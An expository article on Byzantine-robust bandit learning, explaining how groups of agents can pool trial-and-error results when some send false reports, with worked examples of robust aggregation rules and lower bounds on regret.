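# Byzantine-robust distributed and federated bandit learning

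## The problem: learning together when some agents lie

Byzantine-robust bandit learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies how agents can learn by trial and error and pool their findings when some of them may send false reports. The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can fail in any way, including ways that look deliberate. Learning is called distributed when agents work in parallel and exchange information, and federated when they keep their raw data and send only summaries to a central server.

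*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. In the first, a team of robots explores a common environment and reports to a central controller, but an attacker takes over some of the robots. In the second, a group of people try restaurants and write reviews for a recommendation site, but some of the reviews are spam. In both cases, honest reports would help each member learn faster than it could alone, but believing dishonest ones could leave it worse off than if it had learned alone.

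### One agent and two arms

In a bandit problem, an agent pulls one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a random reward. It does not know the arms' mean rewards, and in each round it learns only about the arm it pulled. Its regret is the expected reward it loses over the T rounds by not always pulling the best arm. The gap of an arm, written Δ, is how far its mean reward falls below that of the best arm.

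Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5, both otherwise give 0, and the agent has 10,000 rounds. The gap is 0.1, so an agent that only pulled B would have a regret of 1,000. A simple plan is to try each arm a fixed number of times and then stay with whichever did better. With 10 tries each, the trial adds only 1 to the regret, but the agent picks B about one time in three and then pulls it for the remaining 9,980 rounds, so the expected regret is about 325. With 2,000 tries each, the agent almost never picks B, but the trial adds 200 to the regret. About 300 tries each is close to the best choice, with the trial adding 30 and the remaining chance of picking B adding about 6. The best number of tries depends on the gap, which the agent does not know. The agent therefore has to balance exploring (pulling arms to learn about them) against exploiting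 (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule uses the observed rewards to determine how long to explore. For each arm, the agent adds a confidence width to the average reward so far, then pulls the arm with the highest total. The width is a margin of error of order √(log T / n) after n pulls of that arm. The agent may choose an arm because it has done well or because it has hardly been tried. It stops pulling a poor arm once that arm's width is too small to raise its total above the best arm's.

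Phased elimination works much the same way, but in batches. *Distributed Bandit Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) summarises a version in which the agent pulls every surviving arm on the order of 4^ℓ log T times in phase ℓ, then drops any arm whose average is more than 2^−ℓ below the highest. Each phase quadruples the sample and halves the threshold, so the agent drops an arm with a gap of 0.1 after three or four phases. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) treats a close relative of this procedure as another presentation of UCB. Discarding an arm with gap Δ takes order log T/Δ² pulls, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so every bad arm contributes order log T/Δ. Without any assumption about the gaps, the worst-case regret is of order √(KT log T). The agent never pulls a dropped arm again, which matters a good deal later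 on.

Much of the work on lying agents studies linear bandits. Each arm is a known vector of d features, and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with a single unknown vector, θ*. Pulling one arm therefore gives information about the others. With a finite set of arms, a single agent can keep its regret to order √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The ordinary K-armed bandit is the special case in which the arms share no features and d equals K.

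### What honest sharing is worth

M agents playing for T rounds make MT pulls in total. Wang and colleagues point out that a single agent playing MT rounds could simulate any scheme the group might use, so no scheme can do better than the best single agent with that many rounds. That agent's regret is of order √(dMT). Split among M agents, this is √(dT/M) each, compared with √(dT) for an agent working alone. (Wang and colleagues' linear rate for the group is d√(MT), because they allow infinite sets of arms.) With d = 10 and T = 100,000, ignoring constants, regret per agent falls from 1,000 to 100 when a hundred honest agents share their observations.

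In the two-arm example, ten agents can each try each arm 60 times and pool the results, for a total of 600 tries per arm. They then almost always choose the better arm, and each has a regret of about 6, compared with about 36 for an agent on its own.

Agents can achieve this with little communication. If every agent immediately shares every reward, they send on the order of M²T numbers in total. Wang and colleagues' protocol achieves near-optimal regret for K arms with on the order of M log(MK) numbers in expectation, which does not grow with T. They also prove that the benefit of collaborating disappears if agents send fewer than some constant fraction of M numbers. Relying on so few messages is a drawback when agents lie, because a handful of messages then influences a very large number of pulls.

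Selfish agents, by contrast, can still learn together. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism that sustains collaboration among strategic agents, and with a suitable elimination algorithm, the regret still falls as one over the number of agents. The mechanism relies on agents responding to incentives, which Byzantine agents may not do.

### What one false report can do

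Suppose one of the ten agents lies. The other nine report averages near 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, while the liar reports 0 for A and 1 for B. A server that takes the plain average gets 0.54 for A and 0.55 for B, so it tells everyone to pull B. Each honest agent then loses 0.1 in every round and finishes with a regret of nearly 1,000. The honest averages fluctuate a little, so this lie works in just under two-thirds of runs. If the liar can report any number, it can report −5 for A and 5 for B. The averages are then 0.04 and 0.95, and the server picks B whatever the honest agents observe.

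Refusing reports outside the possible range gives only limited protection. With reports held between 0 and 1, a fraction α of liars can still reverse the order of two arms whenever α exceeds Δ/(1+Δ). That is about 9% of the agents for a gap of Δ = 0.1, and about 1% for a gap of 0.01. Longer sampling does not change this threshold, because the calculation already assumes that the honest reports are exact. Small gaps are also where agents most need help, because they take the most pulls to detect.

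Elimination makes the damage permanent, because once the server eliminates A, no honest agent pulls it again and no later evidence can restore it. The server therefore needs robust aggregation, which means combining reports with a rule, such as the median, that limits how far a minority of arbitrary values can move the result. It also needs wider confidence widths, to allow for lies as well as chance. Mitra and colleagues describe the width as a delicate choice, since the server may eliminate the best arm if it is too tight, and the agents go on pulling bad arms if it is too loose.

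### Byzantine agents and corruption budgets

A Byzantine agent may pull any arm and send any message in any round. Mitra and colleagues also give it complete knowledge of the system, and proofs usually allow such agents to collude. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) lets a Byzantine agent send different messages to different neighbours. Honest agents follow the prescribed algorithm and report truthfully, but they do not know which agents are Byzantine. Regret is counted only for honest agents. The algorithm is usually given an upper limit on the Byzantine fraction α = f/M, where f is the number of Byzantine agents, and α must be below one half. A robot with a broken sensor is Byzantine in the same sense as a hijacked one, so a guarantee that holds under the worst possible behaviour covers both.

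Older work on false data in bandits assumes a different adversary, and its results can seem to contradict those for Byzantine agents. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this model with the example of click fraud. An advertising platform learns which ads people click, and a bot keeps making searches that trigger a rival's ad without ever clicking on it, so that the ad looks unpopular. The rewards the platform observes are themselves corrupt, even though nobody misreports them. The adversary has a corruption budget, C, which is the largest change it makes to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

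Lykouris and colleagues note that an adversary who corrupts only the first O(log T) rounds can make an ordinary elimination algorithm drop the best arm permanently. Their algorithm tolerates such attacks, but its regret is roughly KC times the usual regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced this to the usual regret plus a term of order KC. Its algorithm never drops an arm permanently. It keeps pulling the arms that look bad a few times in every epoch, so it can correct mistakes.

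Every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order C, which Gupta and colleagues prove in a few lines. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two rewards before the learner sees them. The expected amount of corruption is C. Both arms now look like fair coins, so the learner can't tell them apart. If C = 500, this lasts for 1,000 rounds, and the learner would choose the same way if the arms traded places. In one of the two arrangements, it must therefore choose the bad arm at least half the time on average, for an expected regret of at least 500.

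So if the adversary corrupts a constant share of the rounds, both C and the regret grow in proportion to T. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) studies a version in which the adversary can corrupt each round independently with probability η. According to Mitra and colleagues, the paper proves a lower bound on regret of order ηT.

This describes the worst case over gaps, and a learner can still succeed on some corrupted bandits. Gupta and colleagues observe that corruption at a fixed rate η amounts to shifting each mean by up to η. If the means are 0.6 and 0.5 and η = 0.02, the shifted means are at worst 0.58 and 0.52, so a learner can still find the better arm. If η = 0.06, they can become 0.54 and 0.56, and the learner can no longer tell which arm is better. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for heavy-tailed rewards, where the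 difficulty depends on the size of the gap relative to both the noise and the proportion of corrupted rewards.

Liu, Li and Li (2021) extend the budget model to groups in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*. M agents face the same K arms, and C is now the total corruption over all agents and rounds. They prove that the expected group regret of any algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data must include a term of order C. In their algorithm, a leader divides the arms so that each agent tests about K/M of them plus the current favourite. The leader then averages the results. Arms that look bad get fewer pulls, but the leader can reinstate them. The group regret is of order MC, plus K/Δ_min up to logarithmic factors, where Δ_min is the smallest gap.

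That left a factor of M between the algorithm's guarantee and the lower bound, which Liu and colleagues listed as an open question. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, give an additive term of order (L/L_min)C, where L is the number of agents and L_min is the smallest number of agents with access to any single arm. When every agent can pull every arm, the ratio is one and the extra factor of M disappears. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor K from Gupta and colleagues' bound and extend their own method to several agents.

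None of this specifically protects against Byzantine agents. Liu and colleagues' leader accepts its agents' reports as true. It also divides the arms among the agents, so few of them, often only one, report on any given arm. A single lying agent would control the estimates for its whole share of the arms.

Measured by corruption budget, a Byzantine agent is far worse than any adversary in these papers. Hu and colleagues compare it to an adversary with an infinite budget. If one agent in ten misstated a single reward by 1 in every round, that would make C = T, and a bound of order C would be useless. Yet Mitra and colleagues prove that honest agents can have sublinear regret, so that their average loss per round shrinks towards zero, as long as Byzantine agents are a minority. They explain that the server receives clean information from the honest agents in every round, even though it cannot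 tell which reports those are. The coin-tossing example above had no such clean source.

An honest agent can also protect itself more simply, by ignoring the other agents and learning alone, with regret of order √(dT). This works because Byzantine agents can corrupt messages but not the rewards that an honest agent observes itself. A collaborative algorithm is worth running only if its regret is lower.

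The regret bound for Hu and colleagues' algorithm depends on where the corruption falls. The algorithm takes as input the fraction α of bad neighbours it should tolerate. If a budget adversary reaches no more than that fraction of any agent's neighbours, the bound does not depend on C. Otherwise, it includes a term proportional to C.

### What a designer has to settle first

The first design decision is whether to use a server. A server receives all the reports and sends every honest agent the same result, so a Byzantine agent gains nothing by telling different agents different things. In Mitra and colleagues' algorithm, agents report only once per phase, and the number of phases grows with the logarithm of MT. The server-based approach depends on the server being honest, which these analyses assume. A peer network has no such single point of failure, but each agent receives reports only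 from its neighbours, so the share of Byzantine agents among those neighbours matters, not the share in the whole network. A robot with three neighbours, two of them compromised, is outvoted even if the other 97 robots in the fleet are honest.

Agents can share reward estimates or only recommendations. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), they exchange estimates, and each honest agent filters what it receives with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020), agents send only the name of the arm they think best, and the receiver tries that arm itself. A bad recommendation therefore wastes some of the receiver's pulls before it gives up on the arm.

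Recommendations limit the harm but do not remove it, since a lie wastes pulls but cannot override what an agent has observed itself. Vial and colleagues show that a single malicious agent is enough to leave existing collaborative algorithms with no better guarantee than working alone. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) gives the resulting regret as order K log T/Δ for an algorithm without blocking, in which an agent cannot refuse further advice from another whose earlier recommendation turned out badly. That is still logarithmic in T, whereas the false estimate in the two-arm example added a fixed amount to the honest agents' regret in every round. However, an agent that sends only an arm's name passes on much less of what it has learned, and the receiver has to repeat the sampling.

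Finally, the problem depends on whether each arm has the same expected reward for every agent. Mitra and colleagues assume that all agents face the same θ*. Honest reports then differ only by noise, so a report that deviates more than noise can explain is suspect. This assumption may be reasonable for robots measuring the same terrain, but it is doubtful for restaurant ratings. A diner who dislikes spicy food will honestly give low marks to a place that most people love, and a rule that discards outliers will discard hers. Agents may also have access to different arms. Ghaffari and colleagues let each agent pull only some of the arms, which is a problem for majority-based rules when some agents are Byzantine. If only two agents can pull an arm and their reports disagree, no other agent has the data to tell which of them is lying.

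## How to combine reports that may be false

Suppose ten agents have each pulled arm A 100 times and sent the server their average reward. The arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A single reward has a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.5, so an honest agent's average of n = 100 rewards has a standard deviation of σ/√n, or about 0.05. Eight of the agents are honest and report 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.59, 0.61, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.69, which average 0.60. The other two are Byzantine and both report 0 to make the arm look bad, which lowers the plain average of the ten reports to 0.48.

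### Median and trimmed mean

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if their number is even. Here the fifth and sixth reports are 0.57 and 0.59, so the median is 0.58. It would still be 0.58 if the two liars had reported −1,000, and it would rise only to 0.615 if both had reported something very high. No other pair of false reports would move it outside that range. The median withstands any minority of false reports, and the server can compute it without knowing how many are false.

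To compute the trimmed mean, the server discards the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. With f = 2, six reports remain, from 0.52 to 0.62, and their average is 0.577. A false report can remain after trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. This is because the server has discarded f reports on each side of it, and at most f − 1 other agents are lying, so at least one discarded report on each side is honest. The most extreme of M honest reports is typically about σ√(2 log M/n) from the true mean. False reports can therefore shift the trimmed mean by at most order ασ√(log M/n), provided α is not close to one half.

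The trimmed mean makes better use of honest data than the median when few agents lie. If every report is honest and normally distributed, the median is about 25% noisier than the average, so it needs about 57% more data for the same precision. Trimming a few reports at each end adds much less noise. But the server has to choose f in advance, and if more than f agents lie, an arbitrarily large report can remain after trimming.

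### How far lies can move the median

Suppose all αM liars send very low reports. Of the M/2 reports below the median, αM are then false and (1/2 − α)M are honest. Since there are (1 − α)M honest reports in total, a fraction (1/2 − α)/(1 − α) of them are below the median, instead of half. With α = 0.2, this fraction is 0.375. If honest reports are normally distributed, the median is then about 0.32 standard deviations below the true mean, which is 0.016 in the example. For small α, the shift is about 1.25ασ/√n.

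The honest reports also vary by chance, which adds an error of order σ/√(Mn), as it would for an average. The total error of the median is therefore of order

σ(α/√n + 1/√(Mn)).

Mitra and colleagues use a version of this that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. If honest reports are normally distributed, the median is within Cσ(α/√n + √(log(1/δ)/(Mn))) of the true mean, where C is a constant. They use the same C for every α below one half, which cannot be quite right, because the calculation above shows that liars can shift the median by 1.3 standard deviations at α = 0.45 and by 2.1 at α = 0.49. In large groups, the shift grows without limit as α approaches one half. The formula is best read as applying when α is well below one half.

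The α/√n term does not depend on the number of agents. If a fifth of the agents lie, the median sits at the same point among the honest reports however large the group is. Going from ten agents to 1,000 cuts the chance error from about 0.023 to about 0.002, but the shift stays at 0.016. The liars exploit the spread of the honest reports, which only more pulls per agent can narrow. At 10,000 pulls each, the shift would be 0.0016. Mitra and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable.

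### Widening the confidence width

A server that uses the median also has to allow for this shift when it decides whether one arm is worse than another. Its confidence width becomes

Cσ(α/√n + √(log(1/δ)/(Mn))).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this width is 1 + α√M times the width for a group of honest agents. Mitra and colleagues use the same factor in their version of phased elimination, where the width in phase ℓ is proportional to (1 + α√M)2^−ℓ. With α = 0.2, the factor is 1.6 for ten agents, 3 for a hundred and 21 for ten thousand. It grows because adding agents shrinks the honest group's width but not the allowance for false reports.

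Leaving out the allowance for false reports is more dangerous in a large group than in a small one. Suppose 10,000 agents each pull two arms 100 times, the true means are 0.60 and 0.58, and a fifth of the agents lie. The liars can lower the median for the better arm to 0.584 and raise the median for the worse arm to 0.596. This false gap of 0.012 is much larger than an ordinary width of two standard errors, which would be about 0.001, so the server would drop the better arm.

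The extra width means that agents must pull each arm more often. Under Mitra and colleagues' rule, the server drops an arm when its estimate is more than two widths below the highest one. If both estimates are within one width of the truth, the server never drops the best arm, and it always drops an arm with gap Δ once the width is below Δ/4. With a gap of 0.1 and a width that allows two standard errors for chance, an agent on its own needs about 1,600 pulls of each arm. Ten honest agents using a plain average need 160 each, and ten agents using the median and allowing for two liars need about 600 each. With 100 agents, of whom 20 may be lying, each needs about 150. If a fifth of the agents may be lying, each needs at least about 40 pulls of each arm, however many agents join.

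### Averaging within groups first

The calculation above assumes that honest reports are spread symmetrically around the true mean. If they are not, their median can differ from their mean. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and each agent has pulled it only five times. About 59% of honest agents will have seen no reward, so the median of a large group is 0 even if nobody lies, and adding more agents would not help.

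The median of means reduces this problem. The server divides the agents at random into groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the group averages. If it pairs the agents from the last example, each pair has ten pulls in total, and with a large number of pairs the median of their averages is 0.1, the correct value.

Each Byzantine client can corrupt one group's average, so there must be more than twice as many groups as Byzantine clients. Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, illustrate this rule with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, in five groups. For arm A, one possible grouping puts the Byzantine clients with the clients that reported 0.55 and 0.61, and those two groups average 0.275 and 0.305. If the other three groups average 0.585, 0.605 and 0.63, the median of the five averages is 0.585.

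Larger groups give less noisy averages but give liars more influence. Here, two liars make up a fifth of the agents but can spoil two-fifths of the groups. In a large population with these proportions, liars can shift the median of means by 0.034, about twice as far as they can shift the plain median. Groups must also have fewer than 1/(2α) members on average, where α is the fraction of agents who lie. The server can therefore use pairs only if α is below one quarter. Otherwise, it must use the plain median.

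Demirel and colleagues' confidence width depends on the size of the groups, not the total number of clients, so extra clients make it more reliable but not narrower. If every client faces the same mean rewards, the width with α = 0.2 and groups of two is about 3.1σ/√n. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, their formula requires about 120 clients. An agent using only its own pulls would need a width of about 5.5σ/√n for the same reliability, so cooperation still helps. When α is small, the groups can be larger, and the width can fall to order σ√(α/n). The corresponding term for the median is ασ/√n, which is ten times smaller at α = 0.01. The median is therefore the better choice when honest reports are close to normal, as averages of many pulls usually are.

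### Reports that are vectors

In a linear bandit, each agent reports an estimate of all d entries of the vector θ*. The simplest case has two entries. Suppose the same ten agents also report on arm B, whose mean is 0.5. The honest pairs are (0.52, 0.51), (0.55, 0.45), (0.57, 0.55), (0.59, 0.49), (0.61, 0.42), (0.62, 0.59), (0.65, 0.47) and (0.69, 0.52). Both liars send (0, 1). The plain average is (0.48, 0.60), which puts the arms in the wrong order.

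The server could take the median of each entry separately, which gives (0.58, 0.515). This works well with two entries, but errors add up in high dimensions. If each of d entries is off by ε, the whole vector is off by ε√d.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. Each report pulls the estimate towards itself with equal strength, whatever its distance, so a liar gains little by sending an extreme value. For the ten pairs, the geometric median is about (0.58, 0.51).

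*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometric median to combine both the vectors and the matrices that agents send. It approximates this median with a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly averages the reports, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the current estimate. The smoothing keeps the weights finite when the estimate lands on a report. The server replaces anything that is not a vector of the right kind with zeros. The method withstands any minority of lying agents, and the server does not need to know α. The paper also proposes a geometric median of group means for cases where the server knows that α is small.

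The geometric median becomes less accurate as the dimension grows. Honest reports with independent noise in each entry are typically about σ√(d/n) from the truth. If the estimate moves a small distance D from the truth, the average honest report pulls it back with a strength of about D/(σ√(d/n)). This balances the liars' pull when D is of order ασ√(d/n). At d = 100, liars can therefore shift the geometric median about ten times as far as the median of a single number.

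High-dimensional robust mean estimators remove most of this effect. Mitra and colleagues use one by Dalalyan and Minasyan, which they call the iteratively reweighted mean estimator. It relies on the fact that lies large enough to move the average in some direction also make the reports more spread out in that direction than honest noise would. It works as follows:

1. Start from the geometric median of the reports.
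2. Give each report a weight of at most 1/((1 − α)M), with the weights adding up to 1. Choose the weights so that the largest excess of the weighted spread over the known honest spread, in any direction, is as small as possible.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

With ten agents and α = 0.2, no weight can be more than 1/8. Any weight on the false report (0, 1) would greatly increase the spread, so both liars get zero weight and each honest agent gets 1/8. The estimate is the honest average, (0.60, 0.50). Subtler lies would be more effective because they would add less to the spread.

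The error of this estimator is of order (σ/√n)(√(d/M) + α√log(1/α)), where the α term does not depend on d. The guarantee requires α to be below (5 − √5)/10, or about 27.6%, because the denominator in the formula for the number of rounds reaches zero at that fraction. For the ten pairs, eight rounds are enough at α = 0.2, but the formula gives nearly 90 at α = 0.27. The server also has to know the covariance matrix of the honest reports, which describes how much they vary in each direction.

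For linear rewards, Mitra and colleagues combine the agents' reward predictions instead of robustly estimating θ*. The server needs only the mean reward of each arm, which it can predict from each agent's estimate of θ*. For each arm, the server takes the median of the M predictions. These are single numbers, so the error formula for the median applies, with the noise of the prediction in place of σ/√n. Robustly estimating θ* first can add a factor of √d to the regret, so Mitra and colleagues use the reweighted estimator only for rewards that are a nonlinear function of the features, where taking the median of predictions does not work.

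| Rule | Fraction of liars it withstands | What the server must know | Computation | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Below 1/2 | Nothing for the estimate; α for the width | One sort per arm | Single numbers, each based on many pulls |
| Trimmed mean | Below 1/2 | A limit on f | One sort per arm | Few liars and a reliable limit |
| Median of means | Below 1/2, but below 1/4 for groups of two or more | A limit on α | Group averages and one sort per arm | Skewed reports and few liars |
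| Geometric median | Below 1/2 | Nothing for the estimate | Repeated weighted averages of d entries | Vectors of moderate length, unknown α |
| Iteratively reweighted mean | Below about 27.6% | α and the honest covariance | An optimisation over all the weights in every round | Long vectors with normal noise |

### Different and false pull counts

All these rules give each report equal weight, which makes sense if the agents have pulled the arm equally often, but bandit agents often haven't. An agent that had early bad luck with an arm may have tried it 20 times, while another has pulled it 400 times. If all agents were honest, the server would weight each agent's average by its number of pulls, but it knows that number only from the agent's own report. Suppose the two liars in the original example report 0.31 for arm A and claim a million pulls each. The weighted average is then almost exactly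 0.31, and the weighted median is 0.31.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, propose an estimator for this problem called Weighted-Clique. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which actions also affect what situation the agent faces next, but it applies equally to a single arm. Each agent sends only its average and its pull count, so the raw rewards stay with the agent. The server then takes four steps:

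1. It finds the (2αM + 1)-th largest claimed count and reduces every larger count to that value.
2. It puts an interval around each agent's average, extending σ√(2 log(2M/δ)/n) either way, where n is now the agent's reduced count.
3. It finds the largest set of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
4. It averages the reports in that set, weighted by the reduced counts.

In the example, 2αM + 1 is 5 and the fifth-largest count is 100, so the server cuts both false counts from a million to 100. With δ = 0.05, each interval extends about 0.17 either way. If the liars report 0, their intervals do not overlap with any honest one, and the server averages the eight honest reports to get 0.60. The liars do more harm by reporting 0.31, because their intervals then reach 0.48 and overlap with every honest interval except that of the agent that reported 0.69. The largest set is now the two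 liars and the other seven honest agents, and the estimate is 0.53.

The ordinary median would still be 0.58, so Weighted-Clique is not the best choice when counts are equal. In that case, Weighted-Clique's error is of order (σ/√n)(1/√M + α√log M), which is the median's rate with an extra √log M on the α term. However, Weighted-Clique can use unequal counts without assuming they are true. A liar that claims many pulls gets a narrow interval, so its reported average must be close to the honest averages to stay in the set. If it claims few pulls, its average can be further away but has little weight.

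Liars also have limited control over the cut-off. Suppose the honest agents have 400, 400, 200, 100, 100, 50, 50 and 20 pulls. The cut-off, which is the fifth-largest count, is 200 if the two liars claim a million pulls each and 100 if they claim none. More generally, the cut-off always lies between the (αM + 1)-th and the (2αM + 1)-th largest honest counts.

The estimator needs more than 2αM agents with data on the arm, because otherwise the liars could match the honest agents in number. With two liars among ten agents, the server needs at least five reports. If it has only four, and two are 0.6 and two are 0.3, it cannot tell which pair is honest. The proof uses the requirement similarly. At least 2αM + 1 agents have a reduced count equal to the cut-off. The chosen set leaves out at most αM agents, because when all the honest agents' intervals contain the true mean, those agents alone form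 a set of (1 − α)M. The set therefore includes at least αM + 1 agents at the cut-off, and at least one of them is honest. Every liar in the set has an interval that overlaps that honest agent's, which limits how far the liar's report can be from the true mean.

The requirement is harder to meet if the liars send nothing. The honest agents then have to supply all 2αM + 1 reports, so (1 − α)M must be at least 2αM + 1. This gives α ≤ (1 − 1/M)/3, the limit that Chen and colleagues set for their online learning algorithm. The estimator works for any α below one half if enough agents report data.

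Reducing the largest counts discards honest data, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose two honest agents have each pulled an arm a million times and report a mean of 0.60, while two dishonest agents claim as many pulls each but report 0.62. The other six agents are honest but have only 100 pulls each. Even if the server knew that those six were honest, it could not tell which pair to believe, because the mean of their 600 pulls has a standard error of 0.02. In general, the error is at least of order 1/√N, where N is the total number of pulls by the (1 − 2α)M honest agents that pulled the arm least. An arm is therefore hard to estimate robustly when all but a few agents have barely pulled it, even if the honest pulls add up to a large number.

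Pull counts cause another problem even when every agent is honest. The error formulas above treat n as fixed before the rewards arrive, but an agent following the UCB rule pulls an arm less often after disappointing results. Its average for that arm then tends to be too low, because it stops before later rewards can offset the early bad luck. Mitra and colleagues' phased algorithm avoids this because the server sets the number of pulls at the start of each phase and agents report only the rewards from that phase. The server sets the same number for every agent, so it does not need them to report pull counts, which liars could inflate.

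## How many Byzantine agents can be tolerated, and what they cost

Most of the rules in the previous section tolerate any minority of Byzantine agents, and no rule can do better. If half of the agents may be lying, a server that has only their reports cannot identify the best arm, however long they sample. If fewer than half are lying, the server can find the best arm, but the liars still increase every honest agent's regret, and recruiting more agents does not eliminate this increase.

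### Why the limit is one half

Suppose five of ten agents are Byzantine and the server does not know which of two worlds it is in. In world A, arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has 0.5. In world B, the means are the other way round. The Byzantine agents know which world they are in, and they act out the other one:

1. In world A, agents 1 to 5 are honest. Agents 6 to 10 follow the algorithm exactly, except that they replace their real rewards with random ones typical of world B.
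2. In world B, agents 6 to 10 are honest, and agents 1 to 5 invent rewards typical of world A.
3. In both worlds, agents 1 to 5 therefore report that A is better and agents 6 to 10 report that B is better. The server's data have exactly the same distribution in both.
4. If the server gives everyone the same instruction, it must choose arm B equally often, on average, in both worlds. Let p be the share of rounds in which it chooses B. Each honest agent loses 0.1p per round in world A and 0.1(1 − p) per round in world B. The two losses add up to 0.1, so one of them is at least 0.05.

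Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 500 in one of the worlds, and it grows in proportion to T. Longer sampling does not help, because the invented rewards accumulate as fast as the real ones. A tie-breaking rule does not help either, because a server that always trusts agents 1 to 5 makes no mistakes in world A but is wrong in every round in world B.

A larger number of liars can use the same trick. With seven liars among ten agents, agents 1 to 3 are honest in world A and agents 4 to 6 are honest in world B. When either group is lying, it behaves as it would in the world where it is honest. The remaining four agents send nothing in either world.

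The trick fails if only four of the ten agents lie. Six agents are then honest in each world, so at least two are honest in both. Their reports change with the true means, so the server can detect a difference between the two worlds.

### Learning alone as a fallback

The server could avoid this problem by telling each agent to pull whichever arm looks best in that agent's own reports. Agents 1 to 5 would then pull A and agents 6 to 10 would pull B, so the honest agents would pull the better arm in both worlds. But they would learn nothing from one another, so their regret would be of order √(dT), the same as learning alone.

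An honest agent can therefore limit its loss to what it would incur learning alone, but only if it can ignore the server or check the server's instructions against its own rewards. Schemes in which agents exchange only recommendations have this check built in, and in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, honest agents facing many malicious ones do no worse than they would alone. For peers that share estimates, *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* also guarantees regret no worse than that of a standard single-agent algorithm, and strictly better if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours.

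The fallback also requires an honest agent's own data to be clean. Jadbabaie and colleagues study a model in which an attacker may corrupt an agent in only some rounds, and they count the agent's regret in the rounds when it is not under attack. They prove that without communication, the total regret of M agents can be at least a constant times αMT, where α is the fraction of agents that are ever attacked. An agent that is attacked some of the time may therefore need help from the others, which they can give if more than half of them are reliable throughout.

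### A cost that more agents cannot remove

When fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, they cannot make one bandit problem look like a very different one, but they can make it look like a similar one. Mitra and colleagues use this to prove that each honest agent's regret must be at least of order α√T, regardless of the number of agents.

The proof compares two worlds, each with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For α = 0.2 and T = 10,000, arm A has a mean of 0 in both worlds. Arm B has a mean of −0.0032 in world A, where arm A is better, and +0.0032 in world B, where arm B is better. The Byzantine agents report arm A truthfully and lie only about arm B.

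If an honest agent pulled arm B in all 10,000 rounds, its average would have a standard deviation of 0.01. In world A, this average would be below zero with a probability of 62.5%. Out of every 100 agents, 80 are honest, so about 50 honest agents report a negative average and 30 report a positive one. If the 20 liars all report positive averages, the reports split evenly. In world B, the honest counts are reversed, and the liars produce the same even split by reporting negative averages.

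The liars can match the whole distribution as well as the split. Let φ_A and φ_B be the probability densities of a sequence of T rewards from arm B in the two worlds. In world A, each liar draws its sequence from the region where φ_B is larger than φ_A, in proportion to the difference. The sequence that the server receives from any one agent, who may be honest or lying, then has density

(1 − α) max(φ_A, φ_B).

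In world B, the liars fill in the opposite difference, which gives the same density. Each liar can draw its full reward sequence in advance and release one reward per round, so the server's data have the same distribution in both worlds in every round.

This works only if the Byzantine agents have exactly enough probability to fill the difference, so the total amount by which φ_B exceeds φ_A, known as the total variation distance, must equal α/(1 − α). Under this condition, Mitra and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the two possible means of arm B can differ by at least 2α/√T. Arm A's mean lies midway between them, so the gap between the arms is at least α/√T in both worlds.

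The rest of the argument is the same as before. The server chooses each arm equally often, on average, in both worlds, so the two regrets add up to the gap times T, and the larger is at least α√T/2. In the example, the exact gap of 0.0032 gives a regret of at least 16. (The theorem is stated with a constant greater than 1 in front of α√T, but the published proof gives only 1/8.)

This calculation does not depend on the number of agents. Each agent's data look the same in both worlds, so data from a million agents do too. Without liars, a million agents pooling their rewards would find the better arm within about ten pulls each. The liars can keep it hidden for all 10,000 rounds without sending any report that would look out of place coming from an honest agent.

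The construction also shows that in a large group with normally distributed reports, no rule can guarantee a smaller shift than the median's. In the previous section, liars making up a fifth of such a group could shift the median by about 0.32 standard deviations of an honest report. Here, the two possible means of arm B are each 0.32 standard deviations from their midpoint. Any rule must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least that much in one of them.

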